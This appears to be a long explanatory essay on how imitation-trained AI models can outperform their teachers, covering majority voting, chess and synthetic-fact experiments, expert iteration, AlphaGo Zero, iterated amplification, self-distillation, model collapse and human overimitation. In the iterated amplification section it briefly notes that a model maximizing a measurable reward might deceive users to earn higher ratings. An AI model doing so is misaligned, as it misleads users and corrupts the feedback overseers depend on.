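People can use tacit knowledge to recognize an attractive picture even if they could not paint one or explain what makes it attractive. A model that has learned to predict such judgments can search through many possible pictures for the one people would like best. This adds search to imitation, and training on human ratings works similarly.

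### Choosing the most likely answer

The noise mechanism works only if the model doesn't reproduce its teachers' answers in the same proportions. The usual way to avoid this is low-temperature sampling. Temperature is the same parameter used in distillation, but here it is applied when the model answers and is set below 1. This shifts probability toward the answers the model already considers most likely. Near zero, the model almost always gives its most probable answer, which amounts to a majority vote among the people it learned from.

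Suppose that 40% of people give the right answer to a question and that six wrong answers get 10% each. A model that copies this distribution perfectly is right 40% of the time when sampled at temperature 1 and almost always right at a temperature near zero. But if the other 60% of people all make the same mistake, that mistake is the most probable answer, and lowering the temperature makes the model worse.

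| Temperature | Chance of the right answer when errors are scattered | Chance of the right answer when 60% share one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

If all questions were like the one with scattered errors and each person got 40% of them right, the model would outdo everyone. Its answers would contain no new knowledge, because the right answer to each question was already the most common one among people.

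The same method can improve on a single teacher. Zhang and colleagues consider an expert who gives the best answer most of the time and otherwise picks an answer at random. A student trained on this expert's answers would outperform the expert when sampled at a low enough temperature, because no other answer comes up as often as the best one. But a teacher with consistent misconceptions would pass them on in full.

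### Chess players and their blunders

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea using a dataset of about a billion human chess games played on the website Lichess from January to October 2023. They trained separate transformers, each with 50 million parameters, on games between players rated no higher than 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. They gave the models each game only as a string of characters recording the moves and the result, without a picture of the board, the rules or any information about how good each move was.

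To rate the models, the researchers had each one play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of difficulty. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of around 1,500. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass those players. At a temperature of 1, none of the models outperformed the players it was trained on, as the averaging proof predicts.

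The model trained on the weakest group improved on its players by a wide margin. The researchers put its rating at about 1,450, and under standard rating formulas a player with that rating should score about 93% against one rated 1,000. But Lichess starts new accounts at 1,500, so the model was still a mediocre player. This result falls far short of showing that training on strong players' games would produce a superhuman one.

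The improvement came from relatively few positions. The researchers used Stockfish to judge the moves of the model trained on players rated up to 1,000. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the model's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but it made little difference in many positions and added more than 5 points in some. This fits how weak players lose, since they often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder. Different players blunder in different ways, so the majority's choice avoids most of these mistakes.

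Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because its teachers' play was less varied. A player rated 1,000 may play like one rated 1,500 who makes extra random mistakes, but the difference between players rated 1,500 and 2,000 is not just random mistakes. Stronger players share gaps in understanding, which a vote cannot correct. The researchers measured how widely players' moves varied in common positions and found less variety as the rating cap rose. That supports the explanation, but there were only three groups of players, and the measure left out most of the middle of the game, where nearly every position is unique. A simulation with five artificial experts also supports the explanation. The researchers controlled how much the experts' errors differed, and the student outdid the best expert when those differences were large and the temperature was low.

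### Facts that no single expert knew

Abreu and colleagues went beyond voting and studied three ways for a model to surpass its sources, which they call skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. These correspond roughly to Cunningham's noise, specialization and interpolation. They built an imaginary world of about 25,000 people, places and other entities, connected by 54,500 facts. Simulated experts, each with their own true and false beliefs, wrote short paragraphs about it. Because the world was fictional, the language models could not have learned about it during their original training.

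In the denoising experiment, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and believed something false about the rest. A model trained on the writings of 100 such experts answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. On a typical question, about 20 experts gave the right answer, while the other 80 gave many different wrong ones. At temperature 1, the model was only about as accurate as one expert. The experts' mistakes were independent by design, which is the most favorable case for taking a vote among them. Abreu and colleagues note that real non-experts often share the same misconceptions.

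Selection can work even when most people are wrong, as long as people write mostly about what they know. For two experts, a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that a perfect copy can outdo both only if

E[(rₓ(fₐ) − rₓ(f_b)) (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

Here rₓ(fₐ) is expert a's average score on question x, g(a|x) is the probability that a question x in the training data came from expert a, and E is the average over the test questions. In words, the expert who does better on a question must tend to be the one who writes about it.

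The proof starts from the copy's score on each question, which is g(a|x) rₓ(fₐ) + g(b|x) rₓ(f_b). Since the two probabilities sum to one, the copy's lead over expert a is g(b|x) (rₓ(f_b) − rₓ(fₐ)), and its lead over expert b is g(a|x) (rₓ(fₐ) − rₓ(f_b)). If the copy outdoes both experts, both leads are positive on average, and adding them gives the condition.

In the earlier example of doctors and lawyers, suppose a doctor gets 90% of medical questions and 30% of legal questions right, and a lawyer does the reverse. If half the test questions are medical and half are legal, each expert gets 60% right overall.

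| Share of each field's answers that its own expert wrote | Value of the condition | Copy's overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.36 | 78% |
| 50% | 0 | 60% |
| 20% | −0.36 | 42% |

The copy outdoes both experts only in the first case, where it does so at temperature 1 and without any vote. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If the doctor were better at everything and also wrote more about everything, the condition would hold, but the copy would still do worse than the doctor.

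In the matching experiment, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 areas of expertise and gave each expert knowledge of only 1% or 10% of the whole. With enough experts, the model answered almost every question correctly, and its accuracy rose as the experts kept more closely to their own subjects.

Generalization was harder. The model had to connect two facts when no single expert knew both. For example, one expert might know that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another that Morrathis Voidstrider governs Galadron Abyss. The model had to say who governs the place where Glimmerhold died. The training data contained no questions that joined facts from different experts, but it included up to 80,000 connected pairs in which one expert knew both facts, so that the model could learn how such questions work.

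The model answered nearly all questions about single facts correctly, but with all 80,000 examples it connected facts from different experts only 34% of the time. Always guessing the most common answer of the right type would have scored 20%. Training on more varied wordings of the single facts raised the score to 37%. Having the model write down the intermediate step, in this case Galadron Abyss, before its final answer helped most, raising the score to over 60%. This splits the question into two easier ones, each of which some expert could have answered.

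Abreu and colleagues also explain why a model might learn to connect facts. A model can memorize each connected pair separately, or it can store the single facts together with a rule for joining them. If training favors the simplest solution, the model should learn the rule once the pairs clearly outnumber the single facts. This experiment had 80,000 pairs and 54,500 facts, yet the model failed on most of the new combinations. Real training evidently does not find the simplest solution as reliably as the argument assumes. The orbit experiment showed the same gap between what a task rewards and what a model learns.

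### From combining knowledge to discovering it

These experiments refute the claim that a model trained only to imitate people can never outperform all of them. The largest gains came from collecting answers that some teachers already had. Even the connected facts in the last experiment followed directly from two sentences in the training data. Zhang and colleagues say removing errors gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's reach, and Abreu and colleagues say their framework does not cover the discovery of new skills.

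Some researchers are now testing whether models trained only on old texts can make later discoveries. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model on everything people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could find general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on texts from before 1931. After seeing a few example programs, it could write some correct ones when given 100 attempts at each problem. Nobody who wrote its training texts had seen a modern programming language, so although the examples supplied the language itself, the model had applied something it learned from those texts to an entirely new task.

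Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on texts from before 1900 and gave it observations that the physics of the time could not explain. 张 reports that it mostly failed and often just imitated the style of old physics books. It came closest on the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. It suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the light quanta Einstein used to explain the effect in 1905. But the experiment did not test imitation alone, because the model card for one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, lists further training on physics texts and then reinforcement learning on the contradictions between old theories and new observations.

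Both success and failure are hard to interpret in these tests. Old archives contain wrong dates, and 张 reports that the model with the 1930 cutoff sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly. An apparent discovery could therefore come from a later text included by mistake. A failure could mean only that the model was too small or was trained on too little text. Hla's model began with 22 billion tokens of text, a tiny amount by current standards.

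Zahavy (2026), a Google DeepMind researcher, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that the difficulty is more basic. A scientist can derive consequences from known premises (deduction) or find a general rule in many observations (induction). Zahavy thinks that general relativity required a third step, abduction, in which Einstein came up with new premises even though few observations suggested them. In Zahavy's view, language models can prove theorems from Einstein's premises but are "structurally incapable" of arriving at the premises themselves. The experiments with old texts are too small to establish such a strong claim. They do suggest that the Brahe example is the easier kind of discovery, since Brahe left thousands of measurements for a model to learn from, while Einstein had very little data.

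Mathematics may be a middle case, because new concepts can help prove a theorem even when its premises are old. In May 2026 an AI system refuted a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed about 80 years earlier. According to 张, Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist who worked on the orbit experiment, told reporters that this was real conceptual progress because the system had introduced small new abstractions. He added that it had also drawn on ideas already in the mathematical literature. The leading models also train with graders, so a result like this cannot show how far imitation alone would have taken them.

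## The view that a teacher only provides the starting point

A limit on imitation does not have to limit AI progress, because a model can practice what it has copied. Patel argued in October 2025, in a reply to Sutton on the Dwarkesh Podcast, that imitation and practice are stages of one process. By copying people, a model becomes good enough that some of its attempts succeed, and a grader can then reward those attempts. Patel accepted Sutton's point that imitation has no standard of truth, but thought it mattered more whether a model of people helps a system learn from the real results of its actions.

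As evidence, Patel again cited language models' gold medals at the Mathematical Olympiad and the working applications they had written. Nobody knows how to train a model to do these things by reinforcement learning from a random start. He compared human data to fossil fuels, borrowing the analogy from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. Fossil fuels are limited, but civilization could not have gone from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels without them. Patel also expects systems that need no human data to eventually overtake those that start from it. He thinks language models will probably reach human-level general intelligence first and then build these successors.

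He also described next-token prediction as reinforcement learning in which each attempt is one token long. This comparison is loose, since pretraining shows the model the right answer and a reward does not, but the argument about starting points does not depend on the comparison.

### Why some early attempts have to succeed

A model can learn from reward only if some of its attempts score better than others. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method, the model attempts the same problem several times, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score. Suppose a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it gets 1 − 1/8 = 7/8 and each failure gets −1/8, so training makes the steps in the successful attempt more likely. If all eight fail, every attempt gets zero and learning stalls, as Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues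 (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*.

A discussion on the online forum LessWrong, *Tsinghua paper: Does RL Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity*, gives the example of a task that takes 20 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right half the time completes the task about once in a million attempts. The table also includes a weaker model and a stronger one.

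| Success rate at each step | Success rate on the whole task | Chance of any success in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | about 1 in 1.3 billion | less than 0.0001% |
| 50% | about 1 in 1 million | 0.1% |
| 80% | about 1 in 87 | more than 99.99% |

The weakest model would need more than a billion attempts, on average, to earn its first reward, or over 10 trillion tokens at 10,000 tokens per attempt. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* adds that writing takes much more computation time than pretraining on existing text, because the model has to produce its tokens one after another. The strongest model succeeds 11 or 12 times in 1,000 attempts, which is often enough for reinforcement learning to work. Imitation can raise a model from the weakest model's success rate to the strongest's because it provides a correction at every token, even when the whole attempt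 would have failed. Researchers still dispute whether the reinforcement learning that follows adds new abilities or mainly makes rare successes reliable.

### How a model can teach itself

Practice can also take the form of distillation, with the model's own best work as the teacher. The process has four steps:

1. Amplify the model, which means getting better answers from it than it gives at once. It might search through possibilities, reason for longer, make many attempts or use extra information.
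2. Keep the better answers, or give them more weight, according to a grader.
3. Distill these answers back into the model, so that it learns to give them directly.
4. Repeat the process with the improved model.

A simple case shows why this can work. Suppose that a share p of the model's answers are right, and that the grader accepts right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. Among the accepted answers, the share of right ones is

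p′ = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

A student that copies the accepted answers perfectly will be right with probability p′. Each round therefore multiplies the odds of a right answer, p/(1 − p), by a/b. If the model starts at 1% accuracy and the grader accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, the odds triple each round, and accuracy rises to 3%, 8%, 21%, 45% and 71% over five rounds. In every round the student only matches its training data, as the averaging proof assumes, but the grader keeps improving that data.

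If the chance of a right answer started at one in a billion, 15 more rounds of tripling would in theory make up the difference. In practice, a batch of a thousand answers would almost never contain a right one for the grader to keep.

### Expert iteration in the game of Hex

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, used the name "expert iteration" for their version of the loop. They tested it on Hex, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The expert was Monte Carlo tree search, a method that simulates thousands of continuations from a position and runs more simulations on the moves that have done well so far. The apprentice was a neural network that learned to predict which moves the search would favor, without looking ahead.

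The apprentice was trained to predict the share of the search's 10,000 simulations that went to each move. These shares are soft targets, like those in ordinary distillation. A second network was trained only on the move the search chose. The two networks predicted that move about equally well, but the one trained on soft targets was about 50 Elo points stronger, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Soft targets penalize a network less for confusing two moves of similar strength, so training can focus on the decisions that matter.

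After more training, the apprentice played about as well as the search it had copied, winning 87 of 162 games against it. The researchers then used the apprentice to steer the search toward promising moves, and the combined program won 97% of its games against the plain search. Doubling the number of simulations in the plain search gave it only a 56% win rate against the original version.

This stronger search became the next expert. In any one round, the new apprentice cannot become stronger than the expert, as Silver and Sutton's argument implies. But a better apprentice makes a better expert, so this limit rises, and apprentices from late in training comfortably beat earlier experts. If the expert never improved, the version of the method that keeps all its past data would be the same as DAgger.

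The final program used no human games and won 75% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a champion Hex program, when both ran 10,000 simulations per move. A newer version of MoHex was already considerably stronger, so Anthony and colleagues described their program only as competitive with the best.

### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

The best-known comparison between learning with and without a human teacher comes from Go. The early versions of AlphaGo began with a network that learned to predict expert players' moves, then improved through self-play. AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and used self-play alone. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). The ratings in the table come from their tournament, in which each program had five seconds per move.

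| Program | Learned from human games first? | Elo rating | Best-known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 3,144 | Beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 | Beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in 2016 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 | Beat top professionals 60–0 online in 2017 |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | 5,185 | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |

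AlphaGo Zero's training is a form of expert iteration that the DeepMind team developed independently. For each position, the network outputs a probability pₐ for every move a and a prediction v of who will win. A tree search of 1,600 simulations uses these outputs to arrive at better move probabilities πₐ. When the game ends, the rules give the result z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Apart from a small penalty on large parameters, the loss is

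L = (z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ

The first term trains the network to predict the real winner, which improves later searches. The second term is the distillation loss, with the search as the teacher. Each new network also had to win more than 55% of 400 games against the current best network before it could generate training games.

In its first training run, AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of leaving out human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. In separate tests, a newer network design raised playing strength by over 600 Elo points, and merging the older program's two networks into one added about 600 more.

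The researchers therefore trained a network of the same design to predict human moves. It chose the same move as the professionals in 54.3% of positions, compared with 49.0% for the network that learned by self-play. But the self-play network beat the human-trained one within 24 hours of training. It also predicted the winners of the professionals' games more accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.177 compared with 0.207.

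The longer run that produced the rating of 5,185 took 40 days and 29 million games. AlphaGo Master is the fairest opponent for this version because it used the same learning algorithm and network design but started from human games. It also kept some hand-written features from earlier programs, so its 89–11 defeat can't be attributed entirely to the human games. Its 60–0 record against professionals is more relevant to whether learning from people limits a program to their level, since it shows that a program can start by copying people and end up far better than them. Patel draws the same conclusion from AlphaGo. He thinks human data did no harm but stopped helping much at a large enough scale.

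Both parts of the loop, distillation and search, contributed to AlphaGo Zero's strength. Distillation brought the final network to a rating of 3,055 when playing without search, almost as high as the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, which looked many moves ahead using 176 graphics processors. Adding search to the network raised its rating by more than 2,000 points.

AlphaGo Zero could learn without human games partly because every game of Go has a winner. Even if both sides play at random, one of them earns a reward, and a player facing a copy of itself wins about half the time. A language model that gave a proof checker random symbols would fail virtually every time, so it would have almost no reward to learn from. AlphaGo Zero therefore supports Sutton's claim that a system can surpass people without learning from them, but it does not show that a language model could skip imitation.

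### Replacing the rules with a person

Many tasks have no rules that determine a winner. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed a loop called iterated amplification for tasks that may be too complicated for a person to demonstrate or judge directly, such as designing a transit system. The loop is also known as iterated distillation and amplification.

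A person receives a question, splits it into smaller ones, sends these to copies of the model and combines the replies. The model then trains to predict the combined answer directly. At first its replies are useless, so it learns only answers that the person can find alone. Once it has learned those, the person can use its replies to answer slightly harder questions, which the model then learns to answer. If everything goes well, the model ends up approximating the answers of an enormous team of copies of that person.

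Iterated amplification came from concern about safety. A reward that people can measure, such as user satisfaction, may be a poor stand-in for what they want, and a model that maximizes it might deceive users to get higher ratings. Iterated amplification has no separate reward to exploit. The goal is implicit in how the person divides questions and combines answers.

The experiments covered five small computing tasks. In one, the model had to say where an item would end up after the same reshuffling was repeated up to 64 times. A question about 64 repetitions can be split into two questions about 32, and so on down to one. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers, although each question took about twice as much computation. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split up questions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

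The experiments used a hand-written program in place of a person, so, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, they do not show whether people can divide difficult real problems in this way. Mistakes are also less likely to be corrected than in Go. If a person combines the replies badly, the model learns the bad answer and may use it in the next round. Christiano's 2017 post *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* presents AlphaGo Zero as an example of the same loop, with tree search doing the amplification. A commenter noted that in Go somebody eventually wins, which keeps the predictions from drifting away from reality. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general.

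### A model that has seen the answer

In 2026, researchers applied the loop to language models by giving a model information during training that it will not have in use. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), the student sees a problem and writes an attempt. The teacher is the same model with a correct solution added to its prompt, and it scores the attempt token by token, as in other on-policy distillation. This can help because, as Song and Zheng observe, a model can sometimes judge a continuation better than it can write one. (Some image classifiers also improve through a method called self-distillation, but their teachers get no such extra information.)

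The extra information can also be feedback on the attempt. Hübotter and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, a small language model, for a program that returned all the numbers from 1 to n, then told it to leave out n. With this feedback in its prompt, the model gave lower probabilities to the few tokens that had made the range too long and hardly changed the probabilities of the rest. GRPO would have given every token in the attempt the same score.

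The researchers then trained the model on 131 programming-contest problems. Its accuracy rose from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. The student also surpassed its original teacher, which was the same model before training, with error messages and, where available, a correct solution from one of its other attempts added to its prompt. That teacher solved 42.5% of the problems. After 60 training steps, the student solved 48.3% without this help.

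These figures come from the same problems that the model practiced on, although half of the tests in the final evaluation were new to it. They are therefore weak evidence of how well it would do on problems it had never seen. In a separate experiment with unseen questions on science and software tool use, the advantage over GRPO was smaller (70.2% versus 66.6%).

A model can learn from error messages even when every attempt has failed, so the loop depends less on early successes. The researchers tested this on problems that the starting model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts. When the model trained on the feedback from each failure, it needed about a third as many attempts to find a solution as when it simply tried again.

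However, the teacher has to understand the feedback. The method did worse than GRPO on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and its advantage grew with model size. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) criticizes earlier methods for taking this skill for granted, and proposes training the teacher to interpret feedback as well. The teacher also has to change slowly. When Hübotter and colleagues always used the latest version of the model as the teacher, training eventually broke down and accuracy never exceeded 36.1%. With a teacher that stayed close to the original model, accuracy reached 50.6%.

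Other researchers have varied the method. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) lets a model revise its answer after a critique, then trains it to give the revised answer on its first attempt. *HINT-WAM* (2026) extends self-distillation to robots, whose actions are continuous movements rather than tokens. In all these cases, the new information comes from outside the student, in a solution, a test or a critique.

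### Model collapse

Without such information, a model that learns from its own output can get steadily worse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes a 2024 study by Shumailov and colleagues in which each generation of models trained on data produced by the previous one. The models gradually lost information about the original data, a process called model collapse. In the extreme case, which *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) calls total collapse, the model produces the same token every time.

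Chance alone can cause this. Suppose a model uses a certain word once in every 1,000 words, and the next model trains on a 1,000-word sample of its output. The probability that the word is missing from the sample is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it is missing, a model that copies the sample exactly will never use the word, and neither will any later generation. Real training sets are much larger, so the loss is slower, but rare words and facts still disappear first. Nothing in the process favors right answers over wrong ones, so no improvement makes up for the loss. In the earlier formula, a equals b and p stays the same on average.

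One remedy is to keep the original data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) studied linear regression, a simple statistical model, over many generations. The error grew in proportion to the number of generations when each generation's data replaced the previous data, but soon leveled off when the new data were added to the old. Keeping the old data prevents a continuing decline but does not make the model better than its original data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* notes that a model trained on the accumulated mixture can still do worse than one trained on real data alone.

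Improvement also requires a filter. AlphaGo Zero trained on 29 million of its own games and no human ones, and it kept improving because search found better moves and the rules determined who had won. Its improvement shows that self-generated data do not in themselves cause a model to collapse.

Most graders are less reliable than the rules of Go. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyzes filters that make mistakes or have a consistent bias, and finds that the benefit of filtering depends on the size of the bias, how strict the filter is and how much data it passes. Even a small bias can compound over many rounds. Suppose the grader in the earlier example accepts 90% of right answers but 95% of a certain persuasive wrong answer. Each round then raises the ratio of that wrong answer to right answers by about 5.6%, so after 50 rounds the ratio is about 15 times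 its starting value.

### Where the loop lacks a part

The loop needs a way to amplify the model and a way to tell better answers from worse ones. Both are available in Go, much of programming, and formal mathematics, where a proof checker can test thousands of attempts.

Amplification fails when more effort does not produce better answers. Thinking longer does not help if only an experiment can answer the question. Splitting up a question does not help if the difficulty is in seeing the whole problem at once, and feedback does not help a model too weak to use it.

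On other tasks a model can produce many promising answers, but nobody can reliably choose among them. Christiano and colleagues give the example of economic policy, which people could judge by economic growth over several years. But a model that had to wait that long for each score would learn extremely slowly. Human judges can score a proposal sooner, but they may reward arguments that merely sound convincing.

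Where good graders exist, people have usually built them. In Patel's summary of Sutton's position, the tasks that companies use for reinforcement learning are environments that people have built to teach particular skills. A model that no longer depends on human answers may still need people to decide what it practices and to write the tests.

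## How teaching between people differs from training a model

People compared training a machine with teaching a child before AI was a field of research. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) estimated that sixty programmers would need about fifty years to write a program that could pass for an adult in conversation. He suggested instead writing a simpler program that resembled a child's mind and educating it. Turing hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". An experimenter could improve the "child machine" by a process like evolution, but faster, building one version after another, seeing how well each learned, and keeping the changes that helped.

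Turing expected rewards and punishments to provide only part of this education, because they carry so little information. A child who had to discover the words of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. Turing therefore thought the teacher would also need a language in which to instruct the machine. Ord's estimates quantify the same problem for reinforcement learning. Companies now train chatbots in a similar order, with language first and rewards later.

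Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer, pictured a single mind as a series of teachers and pupils. In *Sequences of Teaching-Selves*, a section of *The Society of Mind*, each stage of a child's development learns under the guidance of earlier stages and then guides later ones. An early stage can teach a later one that knows more, because recognizing a solution is usually easier than finding one. Minsky also suggested that a new stage takes control of the child's behavior only after tests show it is at least as capable as the previous stage. AlphaGo Zero's networks had to pass a similar test against their predecessors.

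*Born-Again Neural Networks* (Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues, 2018) compares its method to Minsky's series of selves. The researchers trained new networks to match older ones of the same size, and the new networks made fewer errors. But the older network supplied answers to copy, while Minsky's older self acts mostly as a grader, setting goals and recognizing progress.

### Infants, squirrels and seal hunters

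Sutton and Patel disagreed about children as well as about language models. Patel said that children start by imitating, for example when they try to make the sounds their mothers make. Sutton said that infants wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone showing them how. He argued that even an infant who wants to reproduce a sound has no example of the actions that produce it. He considered formal schooling an exception that nobody should base a theory of learning on, since "squirrels don't go to school." He thought understanding a squirrel would get researchers almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

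Patel replied with an argument from Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist who studies how cultures evolve. Hunting seals in the Arctic takes many steps, from making the bait to preparing the meat so that it doesn't poison anyone, and no individual could reason all of them out. Groups worked them out over many generations, with each hunter copying the elders and perhaps making small changes. Sutton said he saw it the same way, but called this kind of learning a small thing on top of trial and error and learning to predict.

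They therefore agree on most of the facts about seal hunting but disagree about which part of human learning AI should reproduce. A forecast about students and teachers has to account for knowledge that grows from one generation to the next. Squirrels may well show how an animal learns to move and find food, but they don't show how knowledge accumulates, because each squirrel starts again from roughly the same place.

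Sutton's claim that imitation is not a basic way for animals to learn is also too strong, at least for apes. *The pervasive role of social learning in primate lifetime development* describes experiments in which researchers taught apes to copy movements on request and then tested them on new ones. Chimpanzees and an orangutan could copy the new movements, although less accurately than children. While watching an older chimpanzee, a young one acted out cracking nuts without holding a nut or a hammer. Horner, Whiten and colleagues (2006) found in *Faithful replication of foraging techniques along cultural transmission chains* that chimpanzees, like children, can pass a way of getting food along a chain of learners.

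Sutton has a better case about the first months of life. Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at the University of Oxford, argues that newborns do not imitate and that infants have to learn to match other people's movements to their own, whereas many psychologists think people are born with a mechanism for this. She thinks infants gradually connect the sight of a movement with the feeling of making it, for instance by watching their own hands or when adults copy them. Leibo, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *What is the simplest model that can account for high-fidelity imitation?*, similarly expect faithful imitation to emerge in artificial agents from trial and error in the right environment, with very little built in.

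If Heyes is right, children start with trial and error, as Sutton says, and through it they develop the ability to copy, which Patel considers essential. A chatbot learns in the opposite order. It copies text for months before it first attempts a task that anyone scores. We therefore can't infer from the order in which children learn whether imitation is a good start for a machine.

### Copying steps that do nothing

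In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* (Horner and Whiten, 2005), a demonstrator showed 12 young chimpanzees and 16 children aged three and four how to get a reward out of a box. The demonstrator first moved a bolt and pushed a metal tool into a hole on top, which achieved nothing because a barrier blocked the reward. They then opened a door at the front and pulled the reward out with the tool. Each participant used two boxes of the same design, one opaque and one clear, with the barrier visible only in the clear one. The table gives the median share of each group's tool insertions that went into the top hole.

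| Group | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

Chimpanzees copied the useless step when they could not see what it did and mostly dropped it when they could, but children copied it either way. The children were probably not just trying to please the experimenter, who told them to do whatever they thought necessary and then left the room.

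Psychologists call this overimitation, and adults do it too. For *Social Learning in the Real-World* (2016), Whiten, Allan and colleagues put a clear box of this kind among the games at Edinburgh Zoo. As a visitor approached, a researcher posing as another visitor opened the box, performing the useless steps as well. Of the 100 people who watched and then got the reward out, 84 copied some or all of the useless steps. Only 18 of the 121 people who saw no demonstration performed any of them. Adults copied about as much as children.

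Children start copying unnecessary actions at around 14 months, even when they can see that the actions are not needed, according to *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*. Some researchers think people mistake these actions for necessary ones, and others think people copy them for social reasons. The habit varies between cultures. According to *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?*, San and Aboriginal Australian children copied unnecessary actions as often as children in Brisbane, but Aka forager children did so far less than children from Ngandu farming families. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, a review that questions several supposed differences between apes and people, found no evidence that apes copy actions they can see are irrelevant.

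The psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely explain part of human learning with a theory they call natural pedagogy. An infant, they argue, takes eye contact or the sound of its own name as a sign that an adult is about to show it something useful, and assumes the lesson applies beyond the object at hand. The zoo visitors copied a stranger who gave no such signs, so people also copy faithfully when nobody is trying to teach them. But children do consider the demonstrator's intentions. Horner and Whiten cite an experiment in which three-year-olds left out useless actions when the demonstrator said "Oops" after them. Pretraining does not filter examples in this way, because a language model lowers its loss by predicting a writer's slips as well as what the writer meant.

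Overimitation wastes only a few seconds when someone is opening a clear box, but leaving out a step with no obvious purpose could be fatal when someone is preparing meat that could be poisonous. Faithful copying lets a group keep methods that none of its members fully understands, even though it makes each person less efficient at simple tasks.

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, argue that language models do this part of human learning well. They call the models "cultural technologies" that pass on what people already know, and doubt that language and images alone are enough for innovation. To test this, they compared models with people on choosing the usual tool for a job and on choosing an unusual object to replace a missing tool. *Reasoning about Affordances* (2025), a follow-up, reports that people scored 84.9% on choosing the usual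 tool and GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, scored 83.3%. On choosing a replacement, adults scored 95.7%, children 85.2%, GPT-4 75.9% and the older GPT-3.5 58.9%.

The follow-up disputes the conclusion. The gap between adults and children was 10.5 points, larger than the 9.3 points between children and GPT-4, yet nobody concluded that children cannot innovate. GPT-4 also scored 17 points higher than the model before it. Both models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. Developers had also trained both models with human ratings as well as text, so the test could not isolate the effect of imitation.

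### Six differences between a pupil and a model

| | A pupil taught by people | A model trained to copy |
|---|---|---|
| Number of teachers | Family, school teachers, friends and the authors of some books | One model in distillation, or millions of writers in pretraining |
| Information per example | Speech, gesture, sight and touch together, with few repetitions | One token, or the teacher's probabilities for every possible token |
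| Choice of examples | A good teacher chooses them for this pupil | Usually the same, whatever the model has learned so far |
| Asking and testing | The pupil asks questions and tries things out | Neither in pretraining |
| Forgetting | Gradual, and slower with practice | New training can damage old skills, but a saved model loses nothing |
| Copying a finished skill | Every pupil starts again | Anyone with the file can copy the whole model exactly |

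Models learn language from vastly more data than children do. *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* (Cuskley, Woods and Flaherty, 2024) contrasts this training on text with the way children learn, by interacting with people in a world they can see and touch. Children may need less data partly because of what they have at birth. Some researchers compare a model's training to evolution rather than to childhood, although *Symbols and grounding in large language models* notes that nobody has yet tested this comparison experimentally.

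A single example can still give a model more information than it could give a pupil. A chess teacher who demonstrates a move shows one choice, while a teacher model's soft targets give a probability for every move.

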